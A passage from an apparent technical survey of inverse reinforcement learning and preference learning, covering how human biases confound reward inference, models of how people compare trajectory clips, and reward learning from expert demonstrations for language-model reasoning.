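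*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a different condition. The demonstrator may depart from the assumed model, as long as some reward close to the true one would explain the behaviour under that model. The learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does. This condition is close to Skalse and Abate's general condition for a harmless error. The procrastinating writer doesn't meet it, because the reward that best explains six days of waiting under the noisy-optimal model is far from the true one.

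### Why simplicity does not separate preferences from biases

An observer who learns a person's preferences and biases together still has to choose a model of the person. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that keeping the simplest combination that explains all the behavior is not enough to identify the preferences.

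They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. For the writer who finishes on the ninth day, the possible explanations include:

| Planner | Reward |
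|---|---|
| Puts off unpleasant work | Finishing the paper is good |
| Ignores rewards and always waits eight days | Nothing matters |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the writer does, 0 for anything else |
| Does the opposite of what the first planner would do | Finishing the paper is bad |

All four predict exactly the same behaviour. Watching the writer in more environments doesn't help, because each planner can be extended to cover them. An assistant that can't rule out any reward also can't guarantee good results, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

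Simplicity is not enough to eliminate the strange explanations, because those in the second and third rows are almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The simplest explanation is the planner and reward that fit the behaviour and have the shortest program. A short addition to that program runs the planner on the reward, which gives the behaviour. Another short addition turns the behaviour into the explanation in the third row, and a similar one gives the second row.

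The explanation in the fourth row differs from the one in the first by only two changes of sign, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether the writer wants to finish the paper. This argument holds only for a reasonable programming language, because an artificial one could give any chosen explanation a very short program.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it occurs. For example, people change how much they will pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite.

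The result applies to every kind of planner, including trajectory-level and step-level ones. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are about preferences or rationality and can't come from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Choosing a softmax model is one such assumption. Fixing the reward of one action is another, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives it as a way to identify the remaining rewards.

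### Learning biases from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to use weaker assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because someone could consistently do the opposite of what they want. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

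When the rewards for some tasks are known, the observer trains a neural network on those tasks to predict behaviour from rewards. The observer then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks. When no rewards are known, the observer first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

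The researchers tested both methods on simulated demonstrators in grid mazes. Six had no random noise: an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were softmax versions of these. An assistant then planned with the inferred reward, and the researchers measured its true reward as a share of the maximum. The averages over each group of six are:

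| How the observer models planning | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on softmax behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But for the six demonstrators without noise, an exact planner that assumed no bias beat every network, even though five of those demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a network hurt more than learning the biases helped. The results for noisy demonstrators complicate this conclusion, because the exact planner did much worse than the learned ones with most of them. Starting the network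 near optimal was essential, since the method that adapts without known rewards achieved only 3% when this step was skipped.

More recent work suggests that the network's inaccuracy wasn't a fundamental obstacle. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. The network summarises a few trajectories, then predicts the reward of any state it is given. It came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even from extremely poor ones. The approach doesn't require people to be trying to maximise anything, so it could learn from gestures.

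This approach requires the new behaviour to come from the same kind of people and situations as the examples. It also requires the true rewards for those examples, which are easy to get in a game but much harder to get for what someone wants from life. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers who collected such examples from people would have to infer the rewards themselves. If they were wrong about people's biases, the mistake would be in the data from the start.

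Even if a model learns a person's bias correctly, that bias may later change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on human biases, including that of Evans and colleagues and Laidlaw and Dragan, treats a person's policy as fixed. The paper instead infers the preferences of someone who is still learning how to act.

### Choosing the right β

A simpler remedy is to keep the softmax model but estimate β instead of guessing it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give people a known reward to pursue, find the β that best explains their choices, and then use that β to infer unknown rewards.

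Overestimating β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option, can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person with a β of 1 makes five choices between A, worth 1, and B, worth 0. About one time in eight, the person picks B at least three times. Suppose they pick it exactly three times, and an observer considers only this reward and its reverse, starting with both equally likely. An observer who uses a β of 1 concludes that B is 2.7 times as likely as A to be the better option. With a β of 5, the ratio is 148, because mistakes should be very rare at that β. An observer who uses a β of 0.1 concludes almost nothing, which wastes evidence but is safer. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β.

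This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the inferred reward grow or shrink, so a wrong β changes only the reward's units. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had only five pieces of feedback and a list of 1,000 possible rewards, so it could easily become too confident in the wrong reward.

Fitting β can also compensate for some biases that softmax doesn't describe. In simulations, it improved the inferred rewards when people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help when they were too optimistic, because no single value of β suited an optimist across different rewards. Even where fitting helped, using the correct model of the bias often worked much better.

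The right β also depends on what the observer asks people to do. Comparisons between two trajectories revealed more than demonstrations when simulated people chose noisily, and less when they chose reliably. In a separate study, seven people demonstrated paths using a deliberately slippery control and compared pairs of paths. Fitting β improved what the observer learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

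Ghosal and colleagues used a step-level model for demonstrations and a trajectory-level model for comparisons. They chose the step-level model because people can't select a trajectory in advance when outcomes depend on chance. The earlier estimate of 2.62 for a prize worth 4 came from assuming that they can. None of the studies of biased behaviour described here, including this one, tests both models on the same demonstrations.

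### When mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including softmax noise, short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating their control over events. In small random environments, they compared an observer that had the correct model of the person's bias with one that assumed softmax choice at β = 10. The second observer often did worse than it would have by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial beliefs.

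An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed softmax choice. So did an observer who modelled a short-sighted person as discounting the future steeply, when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

With the correct model, irrational people were sometimes easier to learn from than rational ones. Suppose the motorway saves one, two or three minutes, depending on how a driver values different parts of the trip. A perfectly rational driver takes it in all three cases, so an observer can't tell them apart. At β = 1, the driver takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, and an observer can tell which case it is after enough mornings.

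Systematic mistakes can be informative in the same way. In one driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer tried to infer which of four rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same, except those who valued speed highly, who went off the road to overtake. The observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 50% when drivers planned three steps ahead and 25% when they planned seven, which is no better than guessing.

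In the random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make people easier to learn from, but only at some strengths. At extreme strengths, they often made inference harder. The result also depends on the observer knowing the person's bias, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that the observer can't infer it from behaviour alone. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the observer would know their bias, but they haven't tried this with real people.

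## How people compare short stretches of behaviour

People can often recognise good behaviour they couldn't produce themselves. Someone who keeps crashing in Lunar Lander can still tell a smooth landing from a rough one. Researchers therefore show people pairs of short clips, ask which is better, and infer a reward function from the answers.

The reward-rational choice formula treats a comparison as a softmax choice between two options, so the observer knows the choice set. But most clips stop before the task ends, so the observer still has to guess how people score an unfinished task. People might add up the reward so far, judge each decision, or consider what is likely to happen next.

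### Three scores for a clip

Suppose a clip passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and collects rewards r₀, r₁, …, r_{T−1}. The three scores are:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}

regret = Σ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)), summed over the actions in the clip

bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} + V(s_T)

Most research uses partial return, which applies the trajectory-level view to a clip by counting only the total reward within it. Regret is closer to the step-level view because it adds up how far each action falls short of the best one, measured using V*, the best expected return available from a state. Bootstrapped return adds to the partial return the person's own estimate V of the return after the clip, which may be wrong. In all three models, the person makes a softmax choice between clips, favouring low regret or high return.

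Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed regret as a model of human preference in 2022, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, every move has a reward of −1. The first clip shows two moves towards the goal, and the second shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so a person who judged by partial return would pick each half the time. Moving away wastes two moves and takes two more to undo, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has 0. At β = 1, a person who judged by regret would pick the first clip 98% of the time.

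When transitions are deterministic, the values of the states in the middle of a clip cancel, and regret becomes V*(s₀) − (partial return + V*(s_T)). Regret and bootstrapped return then rank two clips the same way if the clips start in the same state and the person's value estimates are correct. Under these conditions, partial return can give a different ranking only if at least one clip stops before the task ends.

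Partial return and regret differ further when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person compares clips of a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to pay a prize or −10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always picks the higher partial return ranks a win above the safe action and a loss below it for either prize, so we can't tell from their answers whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret ranks both gambling clips above the safe one if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

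In principle, noise helps the partial-return observer, because people make mistakes less often as the gap between two clips grows. But at β = 1, a person would prefer the safe action to a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were 11. Telling these rates apart would take very many comparisons.

### A person with the wrong map

Regret has its own weakness, because the observer must know what the person thinks each action will lead to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

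Suppose the grid in the example is a row of eight cells and the robot starts in cell 2. The treasure in cell 8 adds 10 to its reward, and each step subtracts 1. Clip A shows one step left and clip B shows two steps right.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Value of the final cell on the true map | 3 | 6 |
| Value of the final cell on the person's map | 9 | 6 |
| Regret on the true map | 2 | 0 |
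| Regret on the person's map | 0 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return on the person's map | 8 | 4 |

The person prefers clip A because they think it ends with the robot one step from the treasure. An observer who assumes partial return can explain this choice, since clip A has fewer steps. But the same person also prefers one step left to one step right, even though both carry the same penalty, so the observer has to conclude that the person likes the left-hand cell for its own sake.

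An observer who assumes regret and knows the true map similarly infers a large reward on the left, because going left on that map is a mistake for anyone who wants only the treasure. A robot acting on this inference could keep pushing against the left-hand wall.

An observer who assumes bootstrapped return treats the reward r and the person's estimates V as separate unknowns. V can then account for the person's enthusiasm for the left-hand cell, while r represents the treasure and the penalty for each step. The observer can't tell from a single choice whether r or V explains it, but comparisons between clips that end in the same cell help, because V cancels. If one of those clips includes a wasted step and the person prefers the other, the observer can conclude that the person dislikes wasted steps, whatever they think will happen next.

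Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. It has two axioms:

1. Some reward function represents what the person wants. Given two lotteries over endless futures, the person prefers the one with the higher expected total reward (in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1).
2. The person judges clips by imagining how they continue. There is one fixed picture of how the robot and its environment behave, and the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the endless future that starts with that clip and continues according to the picture. In this picture, the share of time spent in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where the robot starts.

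If both axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V gives bootstrapped returns that rank all clips as the person does. In any such pair, r also ranks lotteries over endless futures as the person does, even if the person's picture of the future is false.

The proof constructs such a pair by subtracting a constant from the true reward, equal to the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. Subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change the ranking of endless futures. The condition on starting points makes this average the same everywhere. The condition also excludes a person who thinks the robot will end up permanently at the treasure or in a pit, depending on where it starts.

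Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 per cell, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both simulated people chose exactly as the model assumed.

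With unlimited data, an observer who assumes bootstrapped return also learns the right reward from people who use partial return, because the observer infers that V is zero. But an observer who assumes partial return can learn the wrong reward from people who use bootstrapped return.

All three observers can infer the wrong reward from someone who judges by regret and has the wrong map. Suppose a clip shows the robot pushing against the left-hand wall and staying where it is. This person counts the push as a perfect decision, so even the bootstrapped-return observer may infer that pushing the wall is rewarding. A person who judged by bootstrapped return would see a wasted step. The approach therefore depends on people judging a clip by what happened in it instead of by what they expected each action to do.

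A newer model, from *SP3O* (2026), falls between partial return and regret. It also accounts for what happens after the clip ends, but it assumes only that the person understands what happens under the policy being shown, which they may learn by watching.

### What people preferred in a driving game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on real people with a delivery game. Players drove a van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the game. Each move cost 1, or 2 on brick roads. Some cells also held a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1.

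The researchers taught people these rewards as amounts of money, let them practise, and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips, usually three moves long. They recruited 143 people online but dropped 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences.

Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. The researchers measured each model's average loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56%, so neither model predicted single answers well. Over all 1,812 answers, however, the data are about 10³⁷ times as probable under regret as under partial return.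 This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, although only 50 people gave them.

A more flexible model had separate weights for the value of the clip's first state, its partial return and the value of its last state.

| | First state | Partial return | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped return with correct values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
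| Best fit to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the value of the last state almost as much weight as the rewards in the clip, which is strong evidence against partial return. But they gave the value of the first state only about half the weight that regret requires, which puts their judgements roughly midway between regret and bootstrapped return. The game involved no chance, so it couldn't show whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly.

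Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the answers and computed the best driving policy for each. They scored the policies on the true reward, with 0 for driving at random and 1 for driving perfectly. With the first 1,437 preferences, the regret model's policy scored 0.999 and the partial return model's policy scored −12.7.

This failure occurred because adding a constant to the reward of every move raises both partial returns equally when the two clips have the same number of moves. Rewards of −1 and +1 per move therefore fit the answers equally well, but with +1 the best policy is to avoid the destination and drive around for ever. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because a change that makes avoiding the destination optimal also changes the regret of every move towards it.

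To give partial return a better chance, the researchers collected more preferences, including comparisons in which one clip reached the end of the game sooner than the other. With all the data, both models led to near-perfect driving. With only about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. They also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps and found no statistically significant difference between the models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people compare clips than about which model learns a more transferable reward.

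The regret model also requires more computation, because its values depend on the reward that the observer is trying to learn. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the whole planning problem for each candidate reward by approximating the values from a set of policies prepared in advance. They point out that inverse reinforcement learning initially faced the same difficulty and has made great progress on it.

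### When the learned reward is an advantage function

If people don't judge by partial return, it is puzzling that methods assuming they do often work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. The usual algorithm looks for a function g(s,a) whose sum over each clip predicts people's answers, and treats g as the reward. But if people judge by regret, the function that fits is the optimal advantage:

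A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

This is minus the regret of a single action, so it is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

For a driver on the original commute who leaves jams at the next exit, the motorway has a Q-value of −22 and the back road −24, so their advantages are 0 and −2. A robot that mistakes these advantages for rewards still chooses the motorway. In general, such a robot acts optimally, because the most it can collect from any state is 0, which it gets by always taking the best action.

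The advantage function is in effect the true reward after potential shaping, with each state's optimal value used as its potential. This makes learning to act easy, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

As with other shaped rewards, the mistake starts to cause bad decisions when the environment changes. When the half-hour roadworks begin on the motorway, the learned function still gives the motorway 0 and the back road −2, so the robot takes the motorway.

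Errors in the learned function can also cause trouble in the original environment. Suppose the function assigns +0.1 instead of 0 to the best actions around a loop of roads. A robot that maximises total reward will then go round the loop for ever. Knox and colleagues recommend treating the function as the advantage it is and taking the action with the highest value in each state. This removes the incentive to circle and makes the reinforcement learning step unnecessary.

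### Teaching people to judge as the model assumes

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, updated in 2026) tests three ways to do this in the delivery game. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first method displayed each clip's partial return, or its regret, next to the clip. The second trained people to calculate a score and compare clips by it, with feedback on practice answers. The third and simplest only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

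The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target score favoured, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
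| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the score had a large effect, but it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are meant to reveal. Training is more practical, because people can learn the rule in a game with known rewards and apply it elsewhere. Training worked for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the people trained on regret were tired, because those people found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to work out the score.

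Changing the wording of the question moved people about ten percentage points towards partial return but had no clear effect on regret. The researchers chose the wordings by voting among themselves, so other wordings might work better.

In each control group, people's answers matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the earlier study. But except in the display experiment, the two clips in each pair started in the same place and the game involved no chance, so regret and bootstrapped return with correct values always favoured the same clip. The rule the researchers taught as regret was actually to pick the path with the "biggest possible final score".

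A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. A good decision could then have a bad result, which made it possible to separate judging decisions from judging outcomes. The control group's answers matched regret 65.9% of the time. They matched an outcome-based score, which included the value of the final position, 67.8% of the time. With only ten people, this doesn't settle which kind of judgement is more natural. New questions designed to favour each score did not significantly shift answers towards that score.

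The significance tests in these experiments treat each answer as independent evidence, although groups of nine or ten people gave 50 answers each. The researchers also removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The large effects of training are probably real, but their size in a wider population is uncertain.

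When people's answers agreed more closely with a preference model, the rewards learned with that model were usually better. In one exception, the partial return model did poorly even after people had learned to judge by partial return, because the data contained too few clips that ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results.

### Is it acceptable to change people's answers?

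Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods don't change people's reward functions, only how people express them. This is a reasonable defence of asking a clearer question, because "Which path do you prefer?" leaves it unclear whether to count what might happen after the clip, so two people who want the same thing may answer differently. There may also be no neutral way to ask. The paper cites research by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI would learn from them, and it compares collecting preferences to designing a survey.

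But these experiments can't show that training doesn't change people's values, because the researchers supplied the values. Participants had no strong feelings beforehand about the price of driving on brick. Someone comparing clips of a robot caring for an elderly parent would have their own views, and training that marks some answers as wrong could change those views or teach the person to hide them.

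After the training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. An example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests why people might resist partial return. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet.

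A person can still give that answer honestly if the question is which car has done better so far, and a partial-return observer will interpret it correctly. But the data could mislead if someone later reuses them as a record of what people prefer. Training people to answer by a rule is easiest to justify when they accept the rule and know they are applying it, and when the instructions stay attached to the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers under more than one rule. With a lottery, for example, judgements by partial return would show that winning is better than losing, while judgements by regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

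## Whole answers and single steps in language-model reasoning

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Researchers describe this process at two levels. At the answer level, the whole answer is one action, so a demonstration is one choice among all possible answers to a question. At the token level, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus the text so far. Some researchers instead treat each line of reasoning as an action, which makes the steps longer but keeps the same structure.

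Suppose a model must calculate 15% of 80 and can write only three solutions. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Solution | First step | Second step | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% is 8 | 5% is 4, so the answer is 12 | 30% | 54% |
| B | 10% is 8 | 5% is 5, so the answer is 13 | 30% | 20% |
| C | 80 divided by 15 is about 5 | So the answer is 5 | 40% | 26% |

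Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for differing from the original model. The best policy under this objective gives each answer its original probability times exp(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The last column shows these probabilities at β = 1.

A token-level model reaches the same numbers in two stages. "10% is 8" leads to solutions with a combined weight of 0.3e + 0.3 = 1.12, while the division leads to one with a weight of 0.4. The trained model therefore starts with "10% is 8" 74% of the time. It then gets the second step right 73% of the time, so it does both 54% of the time (0.74 × 0.73). The two descriptions agree because adding a token to a text has a deterministic result, and the trajectory-level and maximum causal entropy models coincide under that condition.

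The two descriptions still suggest different kinds of feedback. Under outcome supervision, a learner sees every step of a solution but finds out only whether the final answer is right. Under process supervision, the learner also gets a label for each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines both formally, along with an intermediate kind in which labels arrive every few steps.

Outcome supervision gives solution B a 0, which penalizes its correct first step along with the mistake in the second. This evens out over many attempts, because the same first step also appears in solution A, but process supervision can mark the mistake straight away. A critic (a model that scores text) can compare two finished solutions if it scores whole answers. If it scores steps, it can point to the first mistake or stop a bad attempt early, but it has to score each step before seeing where that step leads.

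### Step scores from a model trained on whole answers

Training on whole answers can produce step scores as a by-product. A step's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original one. In the example, "10% is 8" scores log(0.736 / 0.6) = 0.20. The correct second step scores 0.38, the mistaken one −0.62 and the division −0.42. The mistake in solution B therefore gets the lowest score, although training used only the final answers.

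The best-known version of this idea comes from Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*. A year earlier, they had introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons of whole answers without a separate reward model. The 2024 paper reinterpreted DPO at the level of tokens. A language model chooses its next token by softmax over scores called logits, just as a maximum causal entropy demonstrator chooses an action by softmax over Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues therefore read the trained model's logits as Q-values, and under this interpretation, the step scores above are advantages.

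Like other advantages, these scores don't show which steps have their own reward. The step "10% is 8" scores 0.20 because it improves the chance of a correct answer, even though the whole reward comes at the end. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of PRIME, which uses such scores as rewards. It argues that if the only feedback is whether the final answer is correct, PRIME just spreads that feedback over the steps and misses other qualities, such as conciseness.

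### When a tool or another person replies

Outcomes again depend on chance when a model searches the web, runs a program or asks someone a question, because the model doesn't choose the response it gets. An observer who treats the whole transcript as one action also treats those responses as the model's choices, so the trajectory-level formula overstates how attractive a risky query is, as it does with a coin flip.

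The remedy is to treat only the model's own tokens as actions and average over the possible replies. Two transcripts with the same query and different results then count as the same decision, with results that differ by chance.

### Learning from expert answers alone

In inverse reinforcement learning for reasoning, the demonstrations are solutions by an expert, who may be a person or a stronger language model. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give a high probability to each token the expert wrote. This gives the model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead learns a reward from the demonstrations and uses it to score the model's own attempts.

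The learning rule is similar to that of the 2008 maximum entropy method, which compares observed feature counts with the counts expected under the model. Here, training raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the answers the model currently generates. Computing the expectation exactly would require summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so researchers have to estimate the expectation from samples.

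*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses demonstrations that contain only a question and an expert's answer. Many lines of reasoning could lead to each answer, and adding up their probabilities is impractical. The paper's method, RARO, therefore lets the model produce any reasoning before it answers and learns a reward for the answer alone.

The reward comes from a critic that is given a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the model. The critic reasons about the answers, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and the model gets 1 if the critic picks the model's answer. In a tie, each gets a reward between 0 and 1. The same network acts as both critic and model and is trained in both roles.

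An earlier design showed the critic one answer at a time. Once the model wrote as well as the expert, the critic could do no better than chance, and its random judgments made training unstable. Comparing two answers with the option of a tie avoids this. If the critic receives a score of 0.55 for a tie, for example, it scores higher on average by declaring one whenever it is less than 55% sure. On the DeepMath maths problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the tie option and to 36.9% without paired answers.

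Cai and colleagues compared RARO with supervised fine-tuning and three other methods that don't need an automatic checker. The first fine-tuned a model on expert answers with reasoning added by the original model. The second used several rounds of DPO to favour the expert's answers over the model's own. The third rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. They also trained a model with a checker that marked each answer right or wrong.

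| Task and model size | Original model | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Trained with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The Countdown task is to combine four numbers to make 24, so checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On Countdown, RARO nearly matched training with a checker, but on DeepMath it was 7 to 10 percentage points behind.

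Judging only the model's answers was enough to change how it reasoned. On Countdown, it learned to try a combination and go back if the result was too high, which the fine-tuned model didn't do. Its accuracy rose from 33% with a reasoning limit of 256 tokens to 61% with a limit of 4,096, while the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed at about 41% at every limit.

The researchers also trained models to write poems, a task with no right answer. GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model's poem better than the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

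### Learning a score for every token

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to score single tokens. A critic that learned only to tell expert text from model text could succeed by recognising the expert's style. They therefore counted a model's solution as a good example if its final answer agreed with the expert's, and as a bad one otherwise. They also made bad examples in the expert's style by inserting errors into expert solutions.

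The critic estimates the probability D that a token belongs to a good solution, and the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D). A probability of 90% gives a reward of 2.2, 50% gives 0 and 10% gives −2.2. The researchers compared supervising the critic at the last token only, at every 15th token and at every token. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on one attempt, averaged over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

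| Training method | School maths (GSM8K) | Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Medicine (MedReason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| Reward from the last token | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Reward from every 15th token | 78.1% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| Reward from every token | 64.2% | 45.6% | 70.3% |

The end-only reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, while the dense reward did so in four. The averages show a clear benefit only in school maths. One model there reached 38% accuracy with the dense reward, compared with 86% with the end-only reward. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense reward's instability to errors in the critic's scores for single tokens, which make the reward noisier.

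However, this experiment didn't test whether giving each step its own credit helps. The training algorithm averaged the scores of all the tokens in a solution and applied that average to every token. The dense version therefore had to score every token but couldn't use those scores to reward the good steps and discourage the bad ones.

Dense scores were more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers changed one number or operation in a correct solution and looked for the largest drop in the critic's score from one token to the next. For the best model, this drop came within one token of the change 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. The headline result of 86% is less impressive because it allowed a distance of seven tokens and used scores for blocks of 15, and chance alone would give 56%. The critic had also trained on solutions with inserted errors, so natural mistakes may be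 harder to find.

Using the critics to choose the best of 16 attempts also beat a random choice in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 percentage points. But the largest gain raised the model whose dense training had failed to only 56%, far below what the end-only reward achieved with one attempt.

Wu and colleagues got better results from step rewards by combining them with feedback on the final answer. Their method, rePIRL, starts from the token-level description and learns a reward for each token from expert solutions. The 2008 algorithm's backward and forward passes would be far too slow for text, so they sample solutions from the current model instead. They weight each solution by exp(r)/π, where r is its total reward and π is its probability under the current model. This corrects for the difference between the solutions the model writes and those the current reward favours.

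The expert was another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 14,000 maths and coding problems. The main experiments also used an outcome reward and gave the step reward only 5% or 10% as much weight. The following table shows average accuracy on five maths tests and two coding tests. RLOO is reinforcement learning with the outcome reward alone.

| Training method | Maths, 3 billion parameters | Coding, 3 billion | Maths, 4 billion | Coding, 4 billion |
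|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| RLOO | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| PRIME | 29.9% | 25.2% | 39.3% | 31.1% |
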